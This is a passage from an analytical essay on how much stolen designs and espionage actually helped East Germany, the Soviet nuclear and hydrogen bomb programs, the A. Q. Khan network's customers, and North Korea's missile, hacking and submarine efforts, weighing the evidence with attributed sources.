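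*Out of Sight* concludes that even Ronneberger's most spectacular successes did not matter, because East Germany still could not narrow its technological gap with the West. Electronics received most of the stolen information, yet over an average three-year period its productivity rose by less than 5 percent in East Germany, compared with about 8 percent in West Germany. The gap might have widened faster without the stolen information. Some of the estimated gain from espionage may even have come from electronics. When Glitz and Meyersson left that industry out, the effect on output per worker fell by about a third and became too uncertain to rely on, although in the working paper the effect on total factor productivity barely changed.

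Espionage helped East Germany fall behind more slowly, but this was of limited use to its planners. The country's engineering firms depended on exporting machines, and the DDR Museum notes that outdated electronics made these machines harder to sell and forced the firms to buy components from the West.

### How the Soviet Union graded its own spying

The Soviet figures concern weapons, which the East German study mostly leaves out. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, gave France thousands of documents about Soviet collection of Western technology, and France shared them with the United States. These documents are probably the main source for the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which cites only information that the United States and its allies had obtained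 directly. This is the CIA assessment that produced the earlier estimates of years saved. It is unsigned, but in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence told a recipient that its graphics and style might look familiar, apparently hinting that the agency had written it.

Soviet weapons designers asked for particular items through their ministries. The Military Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, approved the requests, set aside money and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. One request was for documents and samples that would help with a computer memory for cruise missiles. The American report gives these totals:

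| Measure | Soviet figure |
|---|---|
| Requests, early 1980s | More than 3,500 a year |
| Requests met in full or in part | About one-third a year |
| Hardware collected, 1976–80 | More than 30,000 pieces, about half of them used |
| Documents collected, 1976–80 | More than 400,000, about 20 percent of them used |
| Military research projects said to have benefited, early 1980s | More than 5,000 a year |
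| Research costs said to have been saved, 1976–80 | 1.4 billion rubles |

The 5,000 projects cover virtually all Soviet military research, so "benefited" must have been defined broadly. For most projects the benefit was a higher technical level, which could mean a large improvement or a small one. Theft shortened or removed a stage of research in more than a thousand projects a year, and in some of these it saved two or three years. Soviet officials judged only 5 to 10 percent of the requests they met to be among the most significant, which fits the East German finding that a few items produced most of the benefit.

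Documents on the American F-18 fighter reportedly saved Soviet radar designers about five years and more than a thousand person-years of work. Soviet engineers also copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor and kept most of its part number. But according to the American report, the Soviet Union still took about as long as before to field an advanced weapon, though the weapons were more sophisticated. If testing or factory work set the schedule, a shorter research stage would not have brought a weapon into service sooner. Designers may also have used the time they saved to attempt something more ambitious.

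These numbers probably overstate the value of the theft, because the people who produced them had reasons to estimate high. The ministries that requested the items also judged their usefulness, and the VPK sent the results to the Communist Party's Central Committee. An official who had persuaded the VPK to allot more than 50,000 rubles for documents on the American space shuttle would have been reluctant to report that they were useless. The intelligence services wanted credit for every request they met. Nobody could check the claimed savings, and the published totals do not subtract the time engineers lost on failed copies.

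The American report acknowledges that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but calls these figures conservative, and they do leave out savings on buildings and equipment. Its publishers also had an interest, since they were using it to argue for tighter export controls. According to *Pentagon Sheds Light on How West's Technology Ends Up in Soviet Weapons*, the defence official Richard Perle said at the report's release that the Soviet effort was "vastly greater" than the government had previously believed.

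Even by the Soviet Union's own figures, the financial return may have been modest. In the late 1970s the VPK reserved about half a billion rubles a year for purchases, or 2.5 billion over five years, which is more than the 1.4 billion it reported saving. It must have spent less than it reserved, because it met only about a third of the requests, and the reported savings cover only part of what it acquired. The program's purpose was to improve Soviet weapons, and the figures also leave out the military value of those improvements.

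The Stasi seems to have made more modest claims for its espionage. In a 2016 draft, Glitz and Meyersson cite an internal estimate, reported by Macrakis, that espionage had saved East German industry about 75 million marks in research spending. They themselves put the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year, according to the American Economic Association. The Stasi counted only research that companies did not have to pay for, which can easily miss most of the benefit. The economists counted extra output, so the two figures need not agree.

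Neither estimate changes the overall result for the Soviet Union. The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* concludes that the Soviet economy could not absorb Western technology fast enough to catch up and fell further behind in civilian and military industry. The article attributes this to a lack of economic dynamism and of extensive business contacts with the West, which better spying could not have supplied.

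### Why the estimate does not apply to North Korea

East Germany was well placed to benefit from stolen research. It was an industrial country with many trained engineers, and in electronics it applied for more patents relative to output than West Germany did. It also shared a language with its main target, so stolen West German manuals needed no translation. Its informants were often engineers inside the targeted companies, who could choose what to send and perhaps explain it.

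The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* lists other reasons for caution, including East Germany's planned economy, the trade embargo and changes in spying methods since then. It still presents the findings as relevant to countries with strong central governments, such as China and Russia. That seems reasonable for countries with broad industries and many engineers. North Korea also has a planned economy and is under an embargo, but its industry is much weaker than East Germany's was. If theft helped less in the East German industries that were furthest behind, North Korea should gain even less from the same documents. The study has no data from a country that weak, so it can't be used to estimate how much less.

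## Nuclear programs that worked from stolen designs

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a device that makes it explode. Spies can steal the plans for the device, but to get the material, a state has to find and mine uranium, then build reactors or enrichment plants, and few factories are harder to build. Nuclear programs are therefore a fairly direct test of how much a stolen design helps a country that lacks the industry. Historians know the Soviet case best, because Russian archives began to open around 1990, when several of the leading scientists were still alive.

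### What the spies gave Kurchatov

In July 1941 a British government committee, code-named MAUD, concluded that an atomic bomb could be built within a few years. A Soviet agent in London sent its report to Moscow that autumn, but Moscow did nothing with it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway explains that the German army was approaching the city and that Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of a small Soviet research project, saw the report late in 1942 and judged that very good physicists had written it.

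Klaus Fuchs supplied much more. He was a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. In June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States would drop on Nagasaki two months later. He also reported an unexpected property of plutonium that had forced Los Alamos to abandon an earlier bomb project in 1944. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test, so they could not have discovered the property themselves at the time.

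The documents reached Soviet physicists who could understand them. These physicists had worked on nuclear chain reactions before the German invasion, and two of them had calculated roughly how much uranium a bomb would need. Kurchatov wrote that the intelligence gave him important guidelines and let him bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the work, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book on the program.

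Kurchatov could show the papers to almost nobody, so he presented stolen ideas as his own suggestions in meetings and seminars. This gave him a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition. Many of his colleagues assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem. Some learned only around 1990 how much had come from spies.

This secrecy is one reason the Soviet project repeated so many American experiments, since physicists who did not know that an answer existed had to find it themselves. The few who did know had good reason to check it, because a false figure in the documents could have ruined the first test, and the scientists feared for their lives if it failed. Beria doubted both his spies and his scientists, and when the first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, he asked how he could be sure it was working. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, later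 said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the amount of experimental work.

Khariton's remark is consistent with the stolen documents having saved a lot of time. An experimenter who knows what to measure, and roughly what the answer should be, will finish sooner than one who is still choosing between approaches. Khariton's group was already working on its own design when the documents arrived, but it switched to the American one because that was quicker and safer.

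### Why the copy took longer than the original

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (also in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996), argued that a country building a bomb from another's papers is partly reinventing it. They noted that the Soviet Union took four years from receiving Fuchs's description to testing a copy, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken to produce the original. Khariton first asked for 70 people. His superiors wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. His physicists knew little about mass production, so in 1948 the government sent an experienced mechanical engineer to take over that work.

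Carnegie Quarterly reports that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. It tested one in August 1949, so on this view theft saved it about two to three years.

MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the Soviet project with the American one, which shows how much work a country still has to do when it has the design. The estimate of two to three years saved is relative to the same Soviet project without spies. If the Soviet Union would have needed six or seven years by itself, theft saved it a lot of time, even though the copy took longer than the original. The war had wrecked much of Soviet industry, so Moscow was never likely to match the American schedule.

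Most of the effort in the Soviet nuclear project went into producing fissile material. In 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project, according to official figures that Holloway cites. About half of them prospected for or mined uranium, many in East Germany, and over 200,000 worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium.

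In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of the world's known supply, and the shortage significantly hampered the Soviet project. In 1945 a search party that included Khariton found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town. Khariton recalled that Kurchatov thought this find alone had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The first plutonium production reactor later broke down and stayed shut for a year. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947.

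If plutonium production set the date of the test, as these troubles suggest, a perfect drawing of the bomb would have brought the test little closer. In that case, the two to three years saved must have come largely from other stolen information, such as the reports on plutonium's properties, which helped Kurchatov choose a route and commit to expensive plants early. Public information also gave him confidence to do so. The explosions in Japan proved that a bomb was possible, and in August 1945 the American government published a report disclosing that both plutonium and enriched uranium had worked.

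MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that they cannot separate the time spent on design from the time spent on making material. The dates in their study also show how loosely a program's speed follows its access to someone else's design:

| Program | Began | First test | Years | Design help from an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier program existed |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen documents |
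| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Some papers that Soviet advisers left behind |

Britain's program complicates the view that people matter more than documents. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory to copy the American bomb. Fuchs was especially helpful because spying for Moscow had given him an excellent memory of the laboratory's work. Britain's bomb still took a year longer than the Soviet Union's and ended up rather different from the American one. Experience at Los Alamos could not make up for the program's low priority. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute the delay partly to other British government bodies, which would not release skilled staff, and partly to a smaller budget for making plutonium.

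France, which apparently copied nobody, took about as long as Britain. But by then it could draw on published science and its own nuclear research, so the British veterans may still have helped Britain. The five programs' budgets and starting points differ too much to reliably estimate the value of a design.

The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952 and gave its staff access to the written knowledge of Los Alamos. Livermore deliberately tried something new instead of copying, and its first two tests failed. Scholars often cite this episode, and Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, takes it as evidence that documents are not enough, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Livermore did not fail at copying. The first tests of the other countries in the table all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and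 Spinardi concede is evidence against the strongest form of their argument.

### What Western experts expected

Forecasts from the 1940s give some idea of how reliable the estimate of 1951 or 1952 is. In late 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the US Senate that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if it worked in complete secrecy. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress it would take six years, and two other physicists, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, wrote in 1946 that it would take five. Arthur Compton, who had directed part of the wartime project, said in 1948 that 1952 was the earliest likely date and that 1970 would not surprise him. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest.

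Gordin points out that none of these forecasts explicitly allowed for Soviet spying, which was secret, so they can serve as rough estimates of how long the Soviet Union would have taken without it. Used that way, the CIA's dates imply that theft saved between one and four years, while the dates Groves gave the Senate imply that it saved more than a decade.

The second figure is not credible, because Groves was wrong about much besides espionage. He was right that uranium shortages and ruined factories would slow the Soviet Union down, but he did not foresee how much Stalin would take from a hungry population and from the factories of Eastern Europe to overcome these problems. Any forecast that left this out would have predicted too late a date, even if there had been no spies.

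Kurchatov's own forecast was wrong in the other direction, two years too early, even though he had the stolen documents and knew the state of Soviet industry. An estimate of what would have happened without spies is presumably less certain. Two to three years is a reasonable central guess, but one year or five would not contradict much of the evidence.

### The hydrogen bomb and a stolen mistake

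A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and it can be hundreds of times more powerful. The physicist Edward Teller had been working since the war on an early American concept, later called the Classical Super. Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed account of it in London on 13 March 1948. The concept did not work, but nobody was sure of that until about 1950.

In 1952 Bethe wrote to the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission that every important point of the early hydrogen bomb program had been wrong. He thought a Soviet project based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure". Teller replied that a few changes to the early ideas could well have led Soviet scientists to the right answer. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) explains that the argument was partly political, because if Teller was right, those who had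 opposed his project after the war had let the Soviet Union get ahead.

Soviet records later supported Bethe on the main point. In *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, Goncharov used documents from the Russian presidential archive to show who saw Fuchs's papers. Stalin received a translation in April 1948, and in June the government ordered a serious study of the hydrogen bomb. Yakov Zeldovich, who led one group of theorists, was allowed to read the papers, but a new group under Igor Tamm, which included Andrei Sakharov, was not.

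Within months Sakharov had thought of a different design. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1953, and it was about twenty times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* reports that work on the concept Fuchs had described continued until early 1954 and produced nothing usable. That year Soviet physicists came up with the more powerful type of bomb that the Americans had invented in 1951, and they tested it in November 1955.

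The group without the stolen papers won, but this was not a clean experiment, because the papers also helped to create that group. The government set it up because the intelligence had alarmed Stalin and Beria, and the group's first task was to check Zeldovich's calculations. Fuchs was also not the only source of the mistaken idea, since Zeldovich's group had begun working along similar lines in 1946 and earlier intelligence had described the American concept too. The stolen material was misleading as a design, although it did alert the Soviet Union that the Americans were at work. The Soviet Union had another team looking elsewhere while one followed the false lead, but a country with only one competent team would have lost much more.

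Fuchs's papers contained one idea that later proved essential to the successful American bomb. Soviet physicists did not see its importance in the late 1940s, and neither did Teller until about March 1951. The Soviet Union had the papers for six years before its physicists worked out how the idea could be used.

Some of the stolen data came too late. In March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm see secret measurements of an important nuclear reaction. Officials refused to show Tamm the documents but agreed to send the numbers without saying where they came from. The numbers arrived on 27 April, twelve days after an American journal had published similar figures.

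Wellerstein and Geist suspect that Sakharov's first design contributed far more to the 1955 bomb than American experts have usually thought, because it taught Soviet physicists how such weapons behave. If so, the program gained more from building its own design than from the file it stole. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman argued instead in *The Nuclear Express* that another spy at Los Alamos gave away the secret of the successful design, but historians called their case sketchy, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). Shortly before the 1955 test, Kurchatov and others wrote to the Soviet leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had the same idea, though they thought it probable. Holloway takes the letter as a sign that nobody had stolen the idea.

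### Iran, Libya and North Korea

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium. In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and he took centrifuge designs home at the end of 1975. By his own account, Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978. Besides the designs, Pakistan had Khan himself and suppliers in Europe willing to sell it parts. His network later sold the technology to three other countries.

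Iran and Libya eventually described their purchases to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors. North Korea has not, so its entry in the table relies mainly on the 2006 memoir of Pakistan's then president, Pervez Musharraf.

| Recipient | What arrived | Time until enrichment worked |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Drawings and sample parts in 1987; more drawings, and parts for about 500 machines, in the mid-1990s | About 12 years to small tests with uranium; 19 years to the enrichment it announced in April 2006 |
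| Libya | Complete machines and many parts from 1997, and later drawings of a bomb | Never; it gave up the program in December 2003, after six years |
| North Korea | About two dozen machines, with coaching and visits to Pakistani plants, probably in the late 1990s | Unknown, but probably little more than ten years: in November 2010 it showed American visitors a hall that it said held 2,000 machines |

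Iran had the information and materials it needed to make centrifuges, but many of its machines self-destructed. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) attributes the failures to a mistake in how technicians handled the parts during assembly. The remedy was a simple workshop precaution that Urenco's staff could have explained in a sentence, but Iranian engineers had to discover it by trial and error.

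Carrigan thinks this gap probably delayed Iran by weeks, so only a great many such gaps could explain 19 years. Other causes must have mattered more. Iran was at war with Iraq until 1988, its enrichment work stayed small for most of the following decade, and it suspended much of that work between late 2003 and early 2006 while it negotiated with European governments. It also spent those years training people. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, and Carrigan finds that almost every successful nuclear state sent its first generation of specialists abroad for training.

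Dennis attributes Libya's failure to a lack of people who could use what it bought. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete weapons complex, ready to operate, but Dennis doubts that Libya could have run it without depending on Khan's people for every skill. Libya had previously bought advanced Western weapons that its armed forces could not use. Dennis cites North Korea, by contrast, as a state that is hard to stop, because it had made nuclear weapons a priority and had the time and resources to pursue them. It had also run its own reactor since the 1980s, so it already had experienced nuclear engineers when the centrifuges arrived.

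The order fits the theory of absorptive capacity. Libya received the most equipment relative to its skills and got nothing from it, while North Korea, with much less equipment but far more experience, built a plant. But the three cases make a poor controlled comparison. Libya quit after six years, and Iran had not enriched any uranium six years after its first delivery either. Nobody outside North Korea knows when its first machines worked or how much it bought elsewhere. The three governments also wanted the technology to different degrees, and a program that its leader only half supports may fail no matter how good its engineers are.

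### Three physicists and a simple machine

Some evidence suggests that skill is a much lower barrier than these cases imply. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from public sources. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because it wanted to know how many more countries could get the bomb. The physicists had a design after three years of part-time work. A weapons expert told them it would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026).

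The three had some help that a small country would lack. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and experienced bomb designers calculated and sent back the result. They never had to cast parts or find out why one had cracked. The experiment showed that capable physicists could do without a stolen design, and Nautilus concludes that the real obstacle was obtaining fissile material.

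R. Scott Kemp, a former science adviser at the US State Department, argues that the material is no longer much of an obstacle. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied the history of centrifuge programs in about twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could build the basic machine of the 1960s without foreign help. Fourteen countries managed with minimal staff and equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* reports that thirteen out of twenty had no outside help. Australia's program began with two engineers and had no more than six researchers during its first three years.

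Kemp's evidence is hard to dismiss because it comes from machines that people built and ran, and he interviewed the technical directors of some of the programs. But if the twenty are states that succeeded in building enrichment facilities, as LobeLog describes them, they can't show how often states fail. Several were also rich industrial countries. In Australia, for example, a handful of engineers could count on good local workshops and suppliers. Getting a few machines to work in a laboratory is much easier than running the thousands that a plant needs to make enough uranium for weapons.

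Iraq shows how wide that gap can be. From the mid-1970s it spent heavily on a nuclear program, collected the published science and bought specialised equipment from companies in Germany, the United States and elsewhere. Inspectors who dismantled the program after the 1991 Gulf War found neither enough fissile material for a bomb nor a finished design. An Israeli air raid had destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which explains part of the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of the rest to a shortage of skilled people, who had to learn to use the imported machines.

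Pakistan provides a better test of whether a design helps a state build the bomb itself, because it seems to have been given both a design and material. According to news reports that Dennis cites, China gave Pakistan blueprints in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Pakistan still needed several years to master the design. The supplied uranium largely removes the difficulty that MacKenzie and Spinardi had with the Soviet case, where nobody could tell whether design work or the plutonium supply caused the delay. However, the evidence on Pakistan comes from press reports and unnamed officials.

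A lack of skill need not be a permanent barrier. Dennis calls it a "show slower" because it makes early failures more likely and a program longer and more expensive. Even Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

MacKenzie and Spinardi give reason to doubt that a stolen design is worth much, because the thief still has to acquire the skill to use it. Kemp doubts it for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that a state prepared to develop the skill can start from public information and a simpler machine instead. If he is right, Iran may have spent years struggling with a European design when an easier one would have worked.

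## Missiles, warships, drones and chips in North Korea, Iran and Russia

North Korea learned to build missiles by taking other countries' missiles apart. In 1982 or 1983 it acquired two Soviet-made Scud B missiles and their launch vehicles from Egypt to copy, according to *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*, a briefing from the American non-profit NCNK. As part of the same arrangement, it helped Egypt produce and maintain Soviet missiles that Moscow no longer supported, so its engineers probably gained practical experience too. Yang's *North Korea's Advanced Weapons... Where Did They Copy From?* reports that North Korea also recruited missile technicians after the Soviet Union collapsed. Any files that hackers stole later went to people who had been building rockets for decades.

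### Where the 2017 rocket engine came from

In 2016 North Korea's medium-range Musudan missile exploded at or shortly after launch in seven of eight tests, according to NBC News' *North Korea's new missile technology may have Soviet roots*. In 2017 the country flew two missiles, the Hwasong-12 and the intercontinental Hwasong-14, with a different and much better engine. Michael Elleman, a missile specialist at a London think tank, wrote that no other country had moved from medium-range to intercontinental missiles so quickly. He concluded that North Korea had acquired the engine abroad.

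Elleman proposed that the engine was the RD-250, which a factory near Dnipro in Ukraine had built for a Soviet missile in the 1960s. He suggested that old engines had been sitting in warehouses there. He thought it highly improbable that North Korea had copied the engine from a single specimen, because the country probably lacked the manufacturing equipment that the Soviet factory had used.

In *How North Korea makes its missiles*, Pollack replied that Elleman and an accompanying New York Times article had made crucial mistakes. American intelligence officials said that week that North Korea could probably make such engines itself. RussianSpaceWeb's *The RD-250 engine at the center of an international storm* calls the resemblance superficial and questions whether Ukrainian know-how could explain the engine, because reproducing and drastically redesigning an RD-250 would take so much work.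 The RD-250 has two combustion chambers, while the North Korean engine of 2017 had one. But the difficulty of adapting the RD-250 also counts against the idea that North Korea did everything alone, since designing a comparable engine from scratch would hardly have been easier.

Foreign engineers would solve that problem. In *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program*, Schiller (2019) argues from launches, photographs and design choices that the program received complete missiles and components from the Soviet Union and later Russia, and apparently also engineers who worked in North Korea. He thinks outside help may have resumed in the recent program after a pause in the 2000s.

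In an earlier paper, Robert Schmucker and Schiller went further, arguing that North Korea had procured all its missiles from Russia, or at least built them with foreign support, and that some were single leftover Soviet prototypes, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Schmucker and Schiller on Nork Missiles* (2010). If North Korea had relied only on leftovers, its program should have stalled once they ran out. Instead, it went on to fly solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, which do not use the RD-250. The latest, the Hwasong-20, looks much like its predecessor and offers little more, according to 38 North's *It Is Autumn in North Korea, and the Missiles Are Changing* (2025). Such small changes suggest that North Korea's engineers understand their missiles well enough to modify them, though they may have learned to do so from foreigners.

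There is some evidence of document theft. In 2011 Ukrainian police caught two North Koreans photographing secret documents on rocket propulsion, and a court later sentenced each to eight years in prison. Schiller also told Yang's newspaper that the Hwasong-15, first flown in late 2017, seemed to come from stolen or black-market Soviet technology. He admitted having no direct evidence and reasoned that nothing else could explain such fast progress. But fast progress doesn't show whether North Korea stole the drawings, bought them, or hired an engineer who remembered the design.

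Elleman credits hardware, Schiller credits mostly hardware and people, and Pollack credits North Korea's own work. They disagree about nearly everything else, but none of them treats stolen documents as the main factor. North Korea may well have used some stolen documents, but there is no way to measure from the engine case how much they helped.

### The break-in at a Russian missile maker

North Korean hackers also stole, or tried to steal, from Russia, which was already helping the program. The Japan Times (2023) reported that they had been inside the networks of NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a rocket design bureau near Moscow, for at least five months. In *Comrades in Arms?*, Hegel and Milenkoski identified two separate intrusions. One gave the hackers access to an email server, where engineers may have discussed details missing from their drawings. Nobody could determine what the hackers read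 or whether they took anything.

Two later or ongoing projects could in principle have benefited. One was filling liquid-fuel missiles at the factory and sealing them, so that soldiers need not fuel them before launch. The bureau had used this technique in a Soviet intercontinental missile, and the American missile expert Jeffrey Lewis told Reuters that it would be at the top of his list of useful things to steal there. However, North Korea announced in September 2021 that it was sealing fuel into its missiles, and the earliest known sign of the break-in is from late that year. The files may have helped its engineers deal with leaks or corrosion, but the work began before the theft unless the hackers got in earlier than is known.

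The other candidate is a cruise missile. GZERO Media's *North Korea hacked who now?* notes that NPO Mashinostroyeniya makes Russia's hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly faster than five times the speed of sound. In April 2025 a new North Korean destroyer fired a missile that resembled one of them, the Zircon, according to a South Korean analyst cited in The Boston Globe's *North Korea gets a weapons bonanza from Russia*. The test came three years after the break-in, so the timing allows a connection. But North Korea described its missile only as supersonic. If it took the Zircon's shape from stolen files, it apparently did not get a working copy of the engine, which is the hard part to build.

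Russia had also since become an ally and may simply have provided the design, although it is doubtful how much sensitive technology Moscow is willing to share. No public evidence links any North Korean missile to the break-in. Schiller told Reuters in 2023 that plans would not help North Korea much, because building such a missile takes far more than drawings.

### What the 2024 advisory offers as proof

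On 25 July 2024 American, South Korean and British agencies issued a joint warning about Andariel, a hacking group in North Korean military intelligence. The full title of the FBI's *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign* (2024) gives the campaign's purpose as "to Advance Regime's Military and Nuclear Programs". Readers could easily take this to mean that the campaign has advanced those programs.

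The agencies' evidence is mainly about what the hackers looked for, including information on tanks, submarines, torpedoes, fighter aircraft, missiles, radars, satellites and uranium enrichment. The files included design drawings, contract specifications and bills of materials. From this the agencies infer that one of the group's main jobs is to gather information the nuclear and defence programs need. The inference is reasonable, because a gang that only wanted money would have little use for documents on uranium processing. But it concerns only why the group steals, and the agencies give no example of a weapon that works better because of the theft. They may have such evidence and keep it secret, since publishing it could expose a source inside North Korea.

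The list of targets suggests that the thieves know what their industry lacks. Andariel also sought information on casting, high-temperature metal moulding, machining and 3D printing. A country needs these production methods whether it designs its own weapons or copies someone else's. Instructions for casting a metal part could help several weapons programs, provided that North Korean foundries can get the alloy and maintain the required temperature.

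Park reports in *‘Alarming’: North Korea’s hackers target South’s defence technology to fund weapons programme* that South Korean police and the FBI found Andariel had taken 1.2 terabytes from dozens of South Korean companies, universities and institutes, including plans for a laser weapon that shoots down aircraft. North Korean engineers can read most South Korean documents without a translator, which makes the material easier to absorb, much as a shared language helped the Stasi. The amount stolen is a poor measure of the benefit, since a small share of the stolen items produced most of East Germany's gain.

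### A submarine that was already under way

The best-documented naval theft came to light in June 2021, when South Korea's arms procurement agency disclosed that hackers had broken into Daewoo Shipbuilding and Marine Engineering to look for files on warships and submarines. Officials blamed North Korea. The targets included conceptual research on nuclear-powered submarines, according to *North Korea Likely Behind Hack Targeting South Korean Nuclear Submarine* (2021), by the American think tank FDD. FDD suggested that North Korean developers could "simply copy the stolen designs".

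They could not have done it so simply, because the files held conceptual research, which is closer to an idea than to a design. The files might have shown which layouts an experienced shipbuilder had considered and rejected, but they could not have contained the results of building a nuclear submarine, because South Korea had never built one.

The dates are a bigger problem for this theory. The table compares the submarine's progress with the known opportunities to learn from others. The account of its progress comes mostly from 38 North's *North Korea’s Nuclear-Powered Missile Submarine*, which reconstructs it from satellite images and official statements.

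| Date | The submarine | Possible outside help |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | A shipyard at Sinpho extends its construction hall | None known |
| 2016 | Images show an 11-metre-wide hull section, or a frame for making one | Hackers take warship blueprints from Daewoo, as a South Korean lawmaker said the next year |
| January 2021 | Kim Jong Un says the design is in its final examination | None known |
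| June 2021 | Few parts visible at the yard, perhaps because of COVID-19 | South Korea discloses the later Daewoo break-in |
| September 2023 | Hull apparently under construction | Kim visits Russia |
| 2025 | State media show part of the hull in March and the finished hull in December | Russia reportedly transfers reactor equipment |

By the time South Korea disclosed the second break-in, North Korea had been making or preparing hull sections for about five years and said it had nearly finished the design. Neither theft can explain why the project exists, though the files from the second could still have led to corrections, and the earlier blueprints may have helped with pipes, valves or other ordinary ship parts.

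The slowest part of the vessel to build is probably the reactor, which has to be small, run at high pressure and keep working while the vessel moves. North Korea's much larger experimental power reactor took 13 years from the start of construction in 2010 to first operation in 2023. Even a perfect hull design would have saved no time if the finished hull had to wait for a reactor.

The same hacking group may have stolen research relevant to this bottleneck. In May 2021 it apparently attacked the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, which had studied possible submarine reactors in the 1990s. It is unclear whether the hackers found those studies, and even with them North Korea would still have had to build and test a reactor.

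### Russian help since 2023

Russia could provide the reactor itself. South Korean intelligence says Russia transferred some reactor, turbine and cooling systems in 2025, according to PISM, a Polish research institute. 38 North's *Russian Nuclear Submarine Technology Will Make North Korean Threat More Palpable* (2025) calls such a transfer plausible but unconfirmed. Part of the evidence is a Russian cargo ship that sank off Spain in December 2024 on its way to Vladivostok, reportedly carrying undeclared heavy containers. 38 North's *Tracing Russian Linkages in North Korea’s Expanding Nuclear Complex* (2026) finds that the ship was large enough to carry complete reactors, but that it is too early to verify whether it did.

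When North Korea showed the finished hull of a nuclear-powered submarine, the South Korean analyst Hong Min concluded that the reactor must already be inside, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *North Korea shows finished hull of nuclear-powered submarine* (2025). Shipbuilders normally install a reactor before they close the hull, but a government that wanted an impressive photograph could close an empty hull and cut it open later to install the reactor.

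CSIS's *North Korea Announces Nuclear-Powered Submarine Development* judges it highly likely that North Korea could develop such a submarine only with Russian help. The 38 North article on the submarine is more cautious, noting that North Korea has often produced weapons good enough for its own purposes and might eventually build a crude reactor alone. On either view, hacking played a small part. The reactor is the most difficult component, and if Russia supplied it, little of it came from South Korean files. If Russia didn't, the reactor may not exist yet.

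India's submarine program began in 1983 and did not put a missile submarine into service until 2016, even though India leased and operated Soviet, then Russian, nuclear submarines from the 1980s and received help with reactor design, construction and equipment. 38 North therefore suspects that even extensive Russian help would save North Korea only a few years. A set of stolen concept studies would presumably save much less time than direct help.

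The design of North Korea's new destroyers is also hard to trace to a single source. North Korea unveiled the first, the 5,000-ton Choe Hyon, in April 2025. The South Korean military said Russia might have provided technology, money or other assistance, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow May Have Helped North Korea Develop Its New Warship, Seoul Claims* (2025). The Kyiv Independent's *Russia reportedly helping North Korea build warships* (2025) relays a report that Russia helped extensively to design and build two such ships, each built in just over a year. The blueprints that hackers took from Daewoo in 2016 reportedly included destroyers, so North Korea had at least two possible sources for any strengths in the design. Nobody has publicly matched a feature of the Choe Hyon to a stolen drawing.

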